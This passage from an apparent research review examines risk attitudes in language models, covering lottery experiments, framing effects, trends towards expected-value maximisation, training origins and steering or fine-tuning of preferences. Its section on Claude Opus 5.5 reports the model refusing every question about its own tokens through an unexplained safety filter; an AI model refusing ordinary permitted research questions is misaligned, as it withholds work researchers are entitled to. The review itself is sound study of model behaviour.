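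### A cautious bid in a game without a limit

The experiments so far changed the description of a gamble and tried to keep the gamble itself the same. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the gamble itself, using the St. Petersburg game, to test whether models that give humanlike answers also adjust them sensibly.

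In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite, but people offer only small sums to play.

Most models gave similarly modest answers. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of 28 models named a finite sum, and the median was $10. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if none landed heads. The expected value is then $21, with $1 from each toss and $1 from the case of no heads. They classed 26 of the 28 models as matching that figure. Many models therefore offered more for the limited game than for the unlimited one.

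The standard theories, including expected utility and rank-dependent utility, all rule out paying more for the limited game than for the unlimited one. The two games pay the same unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, which happens about once in a million games, and then the limited game pays less. A chooser with logarithmic utility and no other wealth, for example, would value either game at $4.00 to the nearest cent.

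The models probably bid the expected value when it was finite and otherwise gave a small number that sounded reasonable. Even when the prompt told them to calculate the expected value first, 23 of the 28 gave a finite bid, so the low bids were not caused by a failure to notice that this value was infinite. The sample may exaggerate how common this behaviour is, because Huang and colleagues excluded models that could not work out the game's expected value.

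Other changes had weaker effects. When the prompt gave a model $10,000 and 100 plays, about half of the models bid $100 a play, the most they could afford. Huang and colleagues also assigned the models three jobs with rising pay: sorting farm produce, nursing and managing computer systems. Only four to six of the 28 models, depending on the temperature, raised their bids in step with income. At temperature zero, adding the words "Imagine you are a human" increased the number of humanlike response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 stayed in the same non-humanlike category.

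No people took part in the experiment, and Huang and colleagues based their definition of a humanlike response on earlier research. One of their rules, that a humanlike model must bid less for the limited game, is too strict. A sensible person might bid the same for both games, as the chooser with logarithmic utility would. The finding that models switched to $21 does not depend on that rule.

### Parameters that belong to a model and a prompt

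Wang and colleagues' results show that a new wording can shift λ by different amounts in different models, so a comparison of models by λ can depend on the wording. With numerical odds, Mistral 7B had a λ of 0.57 and Qwen2.5 14B had 1.91. When words replaced the numbers in the riskier option, the values rose to 2.26 and 2.19, which reversed the models' order. Two of these four fits fell short of the study's own standard, which is not apparent from the parameters alone.

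*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that, in two games about shared resources and contributions, a model could strongly favour a pre-filled answer under one wording and almost ignore it after a trivial rephrasing. The study calls this susceptibility "a property of the prompt-model pair".

Rewording a prompt can greatly change models' answers. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent prompt raised the share of answers choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. The prompt's language can also affect results. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two models simulated people's lottery choices less accurately in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

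Framing effects depend on the exact sentences used. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their four scenarios twice, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the gap between gain and loss answers varied by 7 to 50 percentage points across versions, depending on the model. A study that uses only one wording could therefore find a large framing effect or a much smaller one in the same model.

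Ordinary confidence intervals do not capture this variation. For Qwen2.5 32B, the 95% interval for λ ran from 1.13 to 1.30 when the odds were numerical and from 1.95 to 2.09 when the riskier option gave them in words. Both intervals are narrow because Wang and colleagues asked each question 256 times, but repeating a prompt measures only the randomness in the answers to that prompt.

Researchers can account for the effects of wording by writing many versions of each gamble, estimating the parameters for each version and reporting the spread. A parameter can reasonably count as a trait of the model if it varies much less across wordings than across models. The reasoning models' preference for the higher expected value comes close to meeting this standard for lotteries with stated odds, but the λ and γ of most conversational models do not.

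Zhang and colleagues tested three models with conversational prompts. Repeating a question in the same words changed the advice in 7% of comparisons, while switching between stating the chance of success and the chance of failure changed it in 34%. When the prompt stated both chances, the 34% fell to 6.7%, about what repetition alone would produce. Instructing the models to identify both chances themselves and base their advice on them reduced it only to 22.8%. An experimenter who always states both chances should get more repeatable estimates, but those estimates may not apply to a user who mentions only one.

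## Whether newer models simply maximise expected value

In the experiments on wording and format, only reasoning models' preference for the higher expected value came close to surviving every change. The newest models may therefore simply maximise expected value, with no attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this in a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published on 16 November 2026. Several current models behave like expected-value maximisers on small even bets with stated odds. But they become more cautious when millions of dollars are at stake, and some are more cautious on behalf of a person than for themselves. The study used only even bets, so it could not show whether models distort small probabilities or are averse to ambiguity.

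### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

Mikaelson and colleagues offered fifteen OpenAI models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. The models covered five generations in up to three sizes. A risk-neutral model has a certainty equivalent of 9.5 on this test. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models approached neutrality less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02, and GPT-5.4 nano was clearly risk-averse at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

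The answers also became more stable. Mikaelson and colleagues measured how much the certainty equivalent varied when they repeated the same prompt and when they changed irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. With a few exceptions, both kinds of variation fell from one generation to the next and were smaller in larger models.

Mikaelson and colleagues gave four current models from different companies a harder test, rewording the prompt in 37 ways, including legal language and the style of a detective novel. They also added one of about 30 sentences, such as a remark that it was Tuesday or that a poker group would see the answer. The table gives the spread in tokens.

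| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or one at a time | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.022 | 0.185 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in Mikaelson and colleagues' figures, although they write that it is substantially more stable than the others.

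Models' choices seem to have started becoming more regular before they started moving towards risk neutrality. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Choices became less noisy with each version, and loss aversion fell until GPT-4.1 showed none. Fitted risk aversion did not change significantly, which is consistent with GPT-4.1's low certainty equivalent in the token gamble.

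### Does calculation explain the stability?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that calculating expected value explains both trends. A model that works out 0.5 × 20 = 10 and picks the option with the higher expected value will be risk-neutral, and its answers will be stable because rewording the question doesn't change the result. If so, stable answers are not evidence of a settled attitude to risk.

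To test this, they compared formats that make the arithmetic easier or harder. Early models were closer to risk neutrality when they explained their reasoning before answering, and also when they were given all eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time.

The result for reasoning is good evidence, because a model can calculate the expected value as it writes. The result for the list is weaker, because the sure amounts ran from 5 to 15 and the expected value of 10 was exactly in the middle. A model that switched halfway down the list would look risk-neutral even if it hadn't calculated anything.

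The models' written explanations suggest that older and newer models differ in something other than their ability to calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, mostly on realistic stories that contained a gamble. They collected all 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, and had two models from other developers classify the reasons given. Most of the models, old and new, had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers. Arithmetic mistakes accounted for at most 5% of any model's lower-value choices, except in Zhipu AI's GLM family, where they accounted for up to 11%.

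Older models usually calculated the expected value correctly but then chose differently because of the story around the gamble. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose in all seven families. In the GPT family, for example, it rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, but the choices also became less sensitive to the story. In the Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, the story shifted the older models' certainty equivalents in 39 conditions in total, and each newer model's in at most one.

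These results are compatible with the comparison of formats. An early model that had to answer immediately may have been unable to calculate, while one that was allowed to write first could calculate but did not always choose the option the result favoured.

Models can also be stable without maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote stories in which models tended to be cautious, and varied the wording. In three of them, the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording these moved the switching point by only 1% to 6% of the range between the gamble's two payoffs. In three similar stories where the bad outcome was just a low number, it moved by 15% to 24%. A model that always refuses to risk closing the bridge is as predictable as one that always maximises expected value. Calculation may therefore explain why answers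 about tokens are stable, but it cannot explain stability in general.

### Where current models still avoid risk

The table shows how nine models valued three even bets. The first two columns use the token gamble, with the model playing for itself or for a person. The last column uses an even chance of $400 or nothing, with no story and no named beneficiary. Its values are calculated from the study's normalised estimates. The sure amounts were spaced further apart for this bet, so a risk-neutral model scores about $190 rather than $200.

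| Model | 20-token gamble, for itself | 20-token gamble, for a person | $400 gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | $172 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | $165 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | $123 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | $65 |
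| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | No valid estimate |

GLM-5.2 is the clearest exception to the idea that newer models maximise expected value. It valued the dollar gamble at about a third of its average payoff, and on plain gambles it was more cautious than its predecessor, GLM-4.6. Llama 4 Maverick was also more cautious than Llama 3.3. Both newer models were close to neutral when they played for tokens on their own behalf, so a test with tokens alone would have missed their caution.

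#### Larger stakes

In a separate experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble in steps from $10 to $10 million. The gamble always paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal odds. At the top of the range, the model chose between a sure amount and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Value of the largest gamble |
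|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | About 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |

These premiums cannot be explained by an inability to calculate the gamble's expected value, because the prompt stated it. A probability weighting function cannot explain them on its own either. If a model had linear utility and gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, its premium would be 8% at every stake, from $10 to $10 million.

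Expected utility theory allows for a premium that grows with the stakes. A person with logarithmic utility and about $6 million of other wealth would demand a premium of 8% for the largest gamble and almost none for the smallest. A language model may have learned how people treat large sums, even though it has no wealth of its own. GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly risk-neutral over 20 tokens, but not over large amounts of money.

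Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake. The prompt may explain this, since it gave the expected value and the models only had to compare two numbers. On the plain dollar gambles, Llama became more cautious as the expected value rose from $4 to $200. Qwen's answers to those gambles were too erratic, or favoured the sure amount too uniformly, to estimate its risk attitude.

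#### Other people's tokens

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves: Opus 5, Kimi K3, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference was largest for Kimi K3, at about 1.8 tokens. No model was reliably less cautious for a person.

The prompt asked the model to estimate what the person would prefer. The five models' risk-averse answers may therefore reflect a prediction that people dislike risk, which is true on average, rather than the models' own preferences. A model that was risk-neutral for everyone, like GPT-5.6, either predicted that people are risk-neutral or didn't follow the request.

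Mikaelson and colleagues then gave the tokens a use. A person's tokens were worth $10 each. A model's tokens determined how many extra processors it would get, or how strongly its developers would steer its future answers towards helpfulness. Twenty of the 42 valid comparisons showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 was again unaffected. Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had hardly distinguished between beneficiaries before, became slightly more cautious when a person's money was involved.

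#### Realistic stories

The study also put even bets into thirteen stories, six about human affairs such as medicine and farming, and seven about an AI system's own situation. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most stories. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with a risk premium above 20% in six of them.

Opus 5 reacted most strongly to a story about autonomy. Under one set of rules, an AI system could make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. Under the other, it had an even chance of making 80 or 10 of them, an average of 45. In one answer, Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 to the gamble, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34.

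Opus 5's stated reasons were that human oversight catches its errors and that it does not value independence for its own sake. Risk aversion usually means wanting more of the good on offer but disliking the uncertainty, whereas Opus 5's answers rejected the idea that more autonomy was better. The study's risk premium is calculated as if more of each quantity were better, so it cannot distinguish risk aversion from not wanting more.

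GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly cautious in only one story, about a teachers' pension fund. The fund could take a guaranteed annual return for ten years, or an even chance of earning either 12% or 2% a year for the whole period. In one answer, GPT-5.6 accepted a guaranteed 5.5%, although the gamble averages 7%. After ten years of compounding, the gamble would leave the fund at 3.11 or 1.22 times its starting value, and the average of 2.16 is equivalent to a steady 8.0% a year. Even an investor with logarithmic utility would require a guaranteed return of at least 6.9% to turn down the gamble.

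The models defended the safe fund by pointing to the hardship a shortfall would cause. This argument is reasonable and amounts to a utility function that is steeper for losses below the fund's obligations. Their arithmetic was less reliable. In one answer that favoured the gamble over a certain 5%, Opus 5 argued that even an extremely risk-averse investor would value the gamble at about 5.9% a year. That is correct for a single year's return, but over ten years the same investor would value it at only 2.8%.

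#### Refusals by Opus 5.5

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the newest models may be moving towards two extremes, with some persistently risk-neutral and others so cautious that they refuse to answer. The warning about refusals relies on Claude Opus 5.5, which refused every question about its own tokens, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none in almost 36,000 calls.

The refusals do not look like a response to risk. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that returns no explanation. Neither the size nor the spread of a plain gamble predicted them.

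### What even bets cannot reveal

The most important limit of the study is that every gamble had two equally likely outcomes and stated odds. Two choosers can agree perfectly on such gambles and disagree widely about rare events. Take the weighting function

w(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which gives a 50% chance a weight of exactly 0.5, whatever the value of a. With linear utility, any such chooser values the 20-token gamble at 10, the same as an expected-value maximiser. The table shows what three of them would pay to insure fully against a 1% chance of losing $100,000.

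| Weighting function | Value of a 50% chance of 20 tokens | Weight of a 1% chance | Most it would pay for insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6 (inverse S) | 10 | 0.060 | About $6,000 |
| a = 1 (no distortion) | 10 | 0.010 | $1,000 |
| a = 1.5 (S-shaped) | 10 | 0.001 | About $100 |

GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent of 9.49 tokens is compatible with all three rows. It is evidence against a weighting curve that gives a 50% chance much less than half the weight, unless the utility function offsets that underweighting. Tversky and Kahneman's curve, for example, would produce a certainty equivalent of 8.4 tokens with linear utility. The result doesn't show how GPT-5.6 treats unknown odds, because a strongly ambiguity-averse model could have given the same answers.

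In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5.2 took favourable gambles and refused unfavourable ones nearly every time. This result has the same limit, because those gambles also had even odds. Not every model was this consistent in all versions of the task. In a variant labelled "memory", Kimi K2.5 became much less consistent, taking 74% of favourable gambles and 26% of unfavourable ones, while GPT-5 nano hardly changed.

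The best evidence about other probabilities is the comparison of twenty models with 360 people, but it predates the 2026 models and included no probabilities below 10%. It is therefore unknown whether current models overweight or neglect a 1% risk.

### When newer models became more humanlike

*Behavioral Economics of AI*, by Pietro Bini and colleagues (current version January 2026), seems to contradict the trend towards expected value. In that study, newer and larger models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, and fewer answers consistent with expected utility.

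Bini and colleagues tested three models from each of four families: a large recent one, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Each model answered six questions about preferences 100 times. The share of humanlike answers was 27 percentage points higher for the large recent models than for the older ones, and about 22 points higher than for the smaller ones, though the second difference was not statistically significant. With only six questions, one or two unusual ones could account for much of either result.

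Newer and larger models showed the opposite trend on questions about beliefs, such as how to combine a base rate with new evidence. They answered these more rationally, so the models were not becoming more humanlike in every respect.

Four of the six preference questions directly concern prospect theory or ambiguity aversion. The table shows what share of the four large recent models' answers were humanlike.

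| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk when outcomes appear as gains and seeking it when they appear as losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of the four models gave a humanlike answer to the question about probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that matters most for rank dependence. GPT-4's answers were mostly consistent with expected utility. Claude and Gemini always gave answers that were neither humanlike nor rational by the study's definition. "More humanlike" therefore describes an average over several traits, and probability weighting did not contribute to it.

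The studies tested models of different ages, which explains much of the apparent conflict. The twelve models in this study date from 2022 to 2024. GPT-4 is one of the most advanced of them, whereas the comparison by Mikaelson and colleagues starts with GPT-4's generation. Models could have become more humanlike up to about 2024 and then moved towards maximising expected value, perhaps because developers trained them to reason. This remains a guess, because no study has given the same questions to the whole range of models.

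The tasks also differed in whether expected value favoured one option. In the question about gains and losses, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a certain $500 and an even chance of another $1,000, and a person who has received $2,000 chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The options in each pair have the same expected value, so an expected-value maximiser could choose either. The same is true of the probability-weighting question, which comes from Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a certain 5 and a 0.1% chance of 5,000. Bets on Ellsberg's urns also have equal expected value for anyone who thinks the unknown colours are equally likely.

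Mikaelson and colleagues mostly offered sure amounts above or below the gamble's expected value. A model could therefore choose the option with the higher expected value when there is one, as there usually was in their study, and follow a humanlike habit when the two are equal. That habit would still be real, because three models gave the same humanlike pair of answers about gains and losses in all 100 trials, which random tie-breaking could not produce.

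The format may have encouraged such habits. The questions closely followed famous published experiments, and models had to state their choice before explaining it, so those without a separate reasoning stage could not calculate before choosing.

Changing both the certain gain and the certain loss from $500 to $480 would separate the two explanations. An expected-value maximiser would then gamble on the gain and accept the certain loss, which is the opposite of the usual human pattern. A current model that still gave the humanlike answers would not be maximising expected value.

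### Consistent attitudes when there is nothing to calculate

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks that, like most decisions, came without a list of payoffs and odds. They steered a drone through hidden winds, assigned patients to levels of urgency, and divided money among investments with different volatility. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each model completed 100 rounds of every task.

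In each round, the model rated the danger of the situation from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues sorted its actions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve that predicts the level from the danger rating. They use the curve's average height to measure risk attitude, so a model scores higher if it acts more aggressively than another at the same danger ratings.

Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues left Grok 4 out of the calculation that gives perfect agreement. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the agreement is probably not a coincidence, because if the three rankings were unrelated, the chance that any five of the six models would line up perfectly is below 1 in 2,000.

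It is less certain that the order reflects the models' attitudes to risk. Suppose two models always act alike, but one rates every situation 20 points more dangerous. That model will seem bolder at any given rating in all three tasks. A stable habit of giving high or low ratings could therefore look like a stable attitude to risk. The drone task has a further problem, because the models rated the danger after flying, when they already knew how the flight had gone.

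The models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. This agrees with the lottery experiments, where many current models cluster near neutrality, but it does not show that the models were maximising expected value. The patient task penalised too little urgency more heavily than too much, so even a risk-neutral player should lean towards caution, by an amount that depends on how likely the player thinks each mistake is. Two models could both maximise expected value and still act differently because their probability estimates differ. To separate attitudes from estimates, an experimenter would have to ask each model for the probability and penalty it assigns to every outcome, then check its action against those figures.

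## Where risk attitudes in models come from and how they can be changed

Researchers have proposed three sources for these attitudes: human-written training text, later training that makes models cautious, and training in mathematics. The evidence is strongest for the second, though most of it comes from small, outdated models. Researchers have had more success changing these attitudes than explaining them. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can bring a model close to a chosen attitude on the task used in training, but the effect is weaker on other tasks.

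### Copying what people did

In *Mimicry without understanding*, Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, fictitious results showing how people had answered six coin-toss lotteries. Each lottery offered an even chance of winning $6 or losing an amount between $2 and $7. In one version of the prompt, people were loss-averse, with 55% rejecting the lottery with a $4 loss and 75% rejecting the one with a $6 loss. In the other, they were gain-seeking, and 65% accepted the lottery with a $6 loss. The prompt attributed the results to either 10,583 people or 43. The models then chose which lotteries they would accept themselves. The table gives the average λ over 100 runs.

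| Reported behaviour | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | GPT-4o, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 1.257 | 1.218 | 1.742 | 1.742 |
| Gain-seeking | 1.072 | 1.072 | 0.940 | 0.929 |

Both models moved towards the behaviour in the prompt, and sample size made no significant difference. Qwen seems to have copied the majority's answer to each lottery. By the study's method, a chooser who always copied the majority would have a λ of 1.75 in the loss-averse version and 0.929 in the gain-seeking one. GPT-4o copied less. Its λ of 1.072 is close to 1.1, the λ of a chooser who takes every favourable bet and refuses the even one.

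Yechiam and Tarabeih are only partly right to regard the indifference to sample size as a failure of statistical reasoning. If people were evenly split on the $6 lottery, a group of 43 would reject it by three to one only about once in a thousand samples. Even the small sample was therefore good evidence about what most people do with that lottery, though it was poor evidence about the $4 loss, where the reported majority was 55%. More strangely, the models changed their own choices in response to other people's.

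They did so even when those choices were uninformative. In another experiment, the prompt described two currencies of equal value and reported that people preferred 28 units of one to 26 of the other. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, but both models then favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as when people had accepted a smaller sum to get it. However, the prompt also stated that people treat the currencies differently, which may have led the models to infer a preference.

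Putting scientific reports of loss aversion in the prompt had a similar effect. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper. It rose to 1.785 with the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found strong loss aversion, and fell to 1.043 with the abstract of a re-analysis that found almost none. Qwen's λ was 1.170 with the first abstract and 1.047 with the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may simply have followed instructions.

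All these experiments changed the prompt, not the training data. They show that the two models readily copied behaviour described in the prompt, which makes it plausible that models also learn risk attitudes from training text. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text with and without descriptions of human gambling.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict text, and then usually train it to follow instructions. If imitating text were enough to produce a risk attitude, the base model should already have one. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered a 13-item personal finance questionnaire, on which a score of 23 to 28 means average risk tolerance and higher scores mean greater tolerance. They also chose between lotteries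 with two prizes each, and Wang and colleagues measured how often several utility formulas predicted their choices.

| Model | Questionnaire, neutral prompt | Playing a cautious person | Playing an aggressive investor | Lottery choices predicted by the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
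| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that standard utility formulas fit the choices of instruction-tuned models better than those of base models. The evidence for Qwen is doubtful because the published accuracies of its base and instruction-tuned versions are identical to two decimal places for six of the seven formulas, which looks like a copying error. The abstract also mentions a comparison with models aligned by human feedback, but the list of models does not identify any as coming from a separate human-feedback stage.

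The difference is large for the remaining model, Llama. The formula that fitted it best, Epstein–Zin utility, was designed for choices over time, but it ranks single lotteries exactly as expected utility does with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α). The estimate of α for the instruction-tuned model was 3.5, which implies valuing an even chance of $500 or $100 at about $131, although the expected value is $300. The estimate for the base model was 0.9, with an interval from almost 0 to 1.9, so its choices were compatible with anything from near risk neutrality to considerable caution.

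Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made Llama more predictable and more cautious. The questionnaire scores also fell by two to four points in both families. These changes are evidence against text imitation as the whole explanation for the models' risk attitudes. Imitation could still be the source of loss aversion, because every lottery paid only gains. Base models are also hard to test because they often continue a question instead of answering it.

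### Training for caution

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) give stronger evidence in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* that post-training can produce risk aversion. They fine-tuned separate copies of the base version of Mistral 7B, a small model that is now out of date, on examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers, and another copy on all three kinds. They then asked each version whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. The base model usually answered that it was risk-neutral, while the version trained on all three kinds answered that it was risk-averse 98% of the time.

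In an investment task, each model decided how much of $10 to put into an asset that would either double the investment or lose it, with equal odds. The version with all three kinds of training invested less than the base model, and the gap grew when the stakes were larger. Every amount has the same expected value, so training could have changed only how the model chooses among equally good options. That would not explain the results of a second task, in which the trained versions moved money from an American share index into government bonds. Telling them to seek risk did not easily reverse this shift.

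The training also affected forecasts, which do not depend on the forecaster's taste for risk. Ouyang and colleagues had the models read transcripts of company earnings calls and score whether investment would rise. The average score was 0.124 for the base model, 0.050 for the version trained on harmlessness and 0.001 for the version with all three kinds of training. Each kind of training alone made the scores better at predicting the companies' later spending, but with all three combined, the scores no longer predicted it significantly. A score near zero for nearly every company looks more like reluctance to commit than risk aversion. The same reluctance could explain some of the 98%.

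Such training does not always make models cautious. Instruction tuning lowered the questionnaire scores of Llama and Qwen only slightly, and GPT-5.6 was almost risk-neutral on small even bets. The effect probably depends on which examples a developer uses and how many.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer models gave more humanlike answers to preference questions partly because developers relied more on training with human feedback, which rewards answers people like. Their experiment cannot test this because all twelve models, old and new, had received this training.

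### Training in mathematics

Ge and colleagues compared open-weight models and pointed to mathematical training as the main reason some of them maximise expected value. The results for Qwen2.5-Math offer little support for this explanation. It scored about the same as the Qwen base model on the questionnaire, and formulas predicted its lottery choices about as well as they predicted the base model's. DeepSeek's model, which was trained on a reasoning model's answers, was the least predictable of the six.

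However, Wang and colleagues limited every reply to 50 text tokens and asked for only a letter, which left little room for calculation. The experiment therefore suggests that mathematical training does not change a model's immediate choices, but it does not show whether training changes the choices a model makes after working through the problem. Tak and colleagues found that the same Qwen3 model chose differently with and without written reasoning, so training may give a model the ability to calculate, while the response format may determine whether it uses that ability. Testing this would require versions of one base model with and without mathematical training, each given the same lotteries and enough room to reason.

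### Asking for a different attitude

The simplest way to change a model's risk attitude is to ask for a different one in the prompt. Bini and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points. Asking the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. These changes are small given that humanlike answers often made up more than half of the total.

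Beyond its effect on preferences, the first sentence raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how much a small sample reveals, by 3.3 percentage points, though this estimate was less certain. Bini and colleagues did not report a test on practical decisions.

Longer instructions were less effective. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce biases in three questions about prospect theory. This may be because the study's standard template put the choice before the explanation.

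Giving the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of humanlike answers by about 20, even though the summary ended with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. This is better evidence of copying than GPT-4o's response to the loss-aversion abstracts, because here the models moved towards the described behaviour despite being told to avoid it.

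Changing the layout of the questions was more successful. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer all the coin-toss lotteries together, being told how other people behaved affected its choices only where the gain and the loss were equal. In those lotteries, copying other people does not lower the expected value.

Asking models to play a role changed their questionnaire scores the most. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 14.7 as a cautious person and 42.2 as an aggressive investor. Such scores measure how well a model can act out a description, and many of the questions are easy to answer in character. Models had more difficulty matching a precise attitude. When Wang and colleagues showed models up to 40 choices generated by a particular utility function and asked them to continue the pattern, extra examples did not improve their accuracy.

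### Adding a signal to the activations

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths's map of Gemma 2 9B's preferences was also the starting point for a method of changing them. As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model is running. Zhu and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

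1. They asked Gemma for a one-word reaction to each gamble and recorded the activations.
2. They used a regression to find which activations best predicted how strongly Gemma preferred the gamble, according to the map.
3. They used the regression coefficients as the steering vector v, and replaced the activations h with h + cv.

A positive c should make the model bolder, and a negative c more cautious. Zhu and colleagues tested the vector on four choices that Gemma had not made during the mapping, such as $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and similar choices with losses. The vector shifted the probability of gambling in the intended direction. A vector built from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect, so the information about Gemma's choices helped.

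Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on tasks very different from the original one. Gemma rated how risky 150 activities were, from betting on horses to cheating in an exam, and completed sentences about them. The vectors changed both the ratings and the wording of the completions. But they worked best on choices when added at layer 39 and on ratings when added at layer 8. The researchers picked the best layer for each task using the same items they used to measure success, so the reported effects are probably larger than a user would get on new questions.

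Besides changing Gemma's willingness to gamble, the vector had the side effect of changing its moral judgments. In the sentence completions, Gemma described stealing a cable television connection as a relatively minor offence when pushed strongly towards risk-seeking, but called the theft unethical when pushed the other way. The method works only on open-weight models.

### Training towards a chosen target

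Fine-tuning has produced the most precise changes. Buchanan and Foster trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, which measures risk aversion in their portfolio task. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated both utilities under the target β and trained the model until the gap between the logits of A and B was proportional to the difference in utility.

In the earlier choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, the model's original β of about 0.009 gives utilities of 3.9 and 1.0, so the model should choose the safer portfolio. A target β of 0.0001 gives utilities of 5.0 and 9.9. The logit for the riskier portfolio should then be 4.9 higher, so the model should choose it 99% of the time at temperature 1.

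| Target β | β measured after training | Effect of an irrelevant third option (1 = none), trained on the target alone | The same, with added consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
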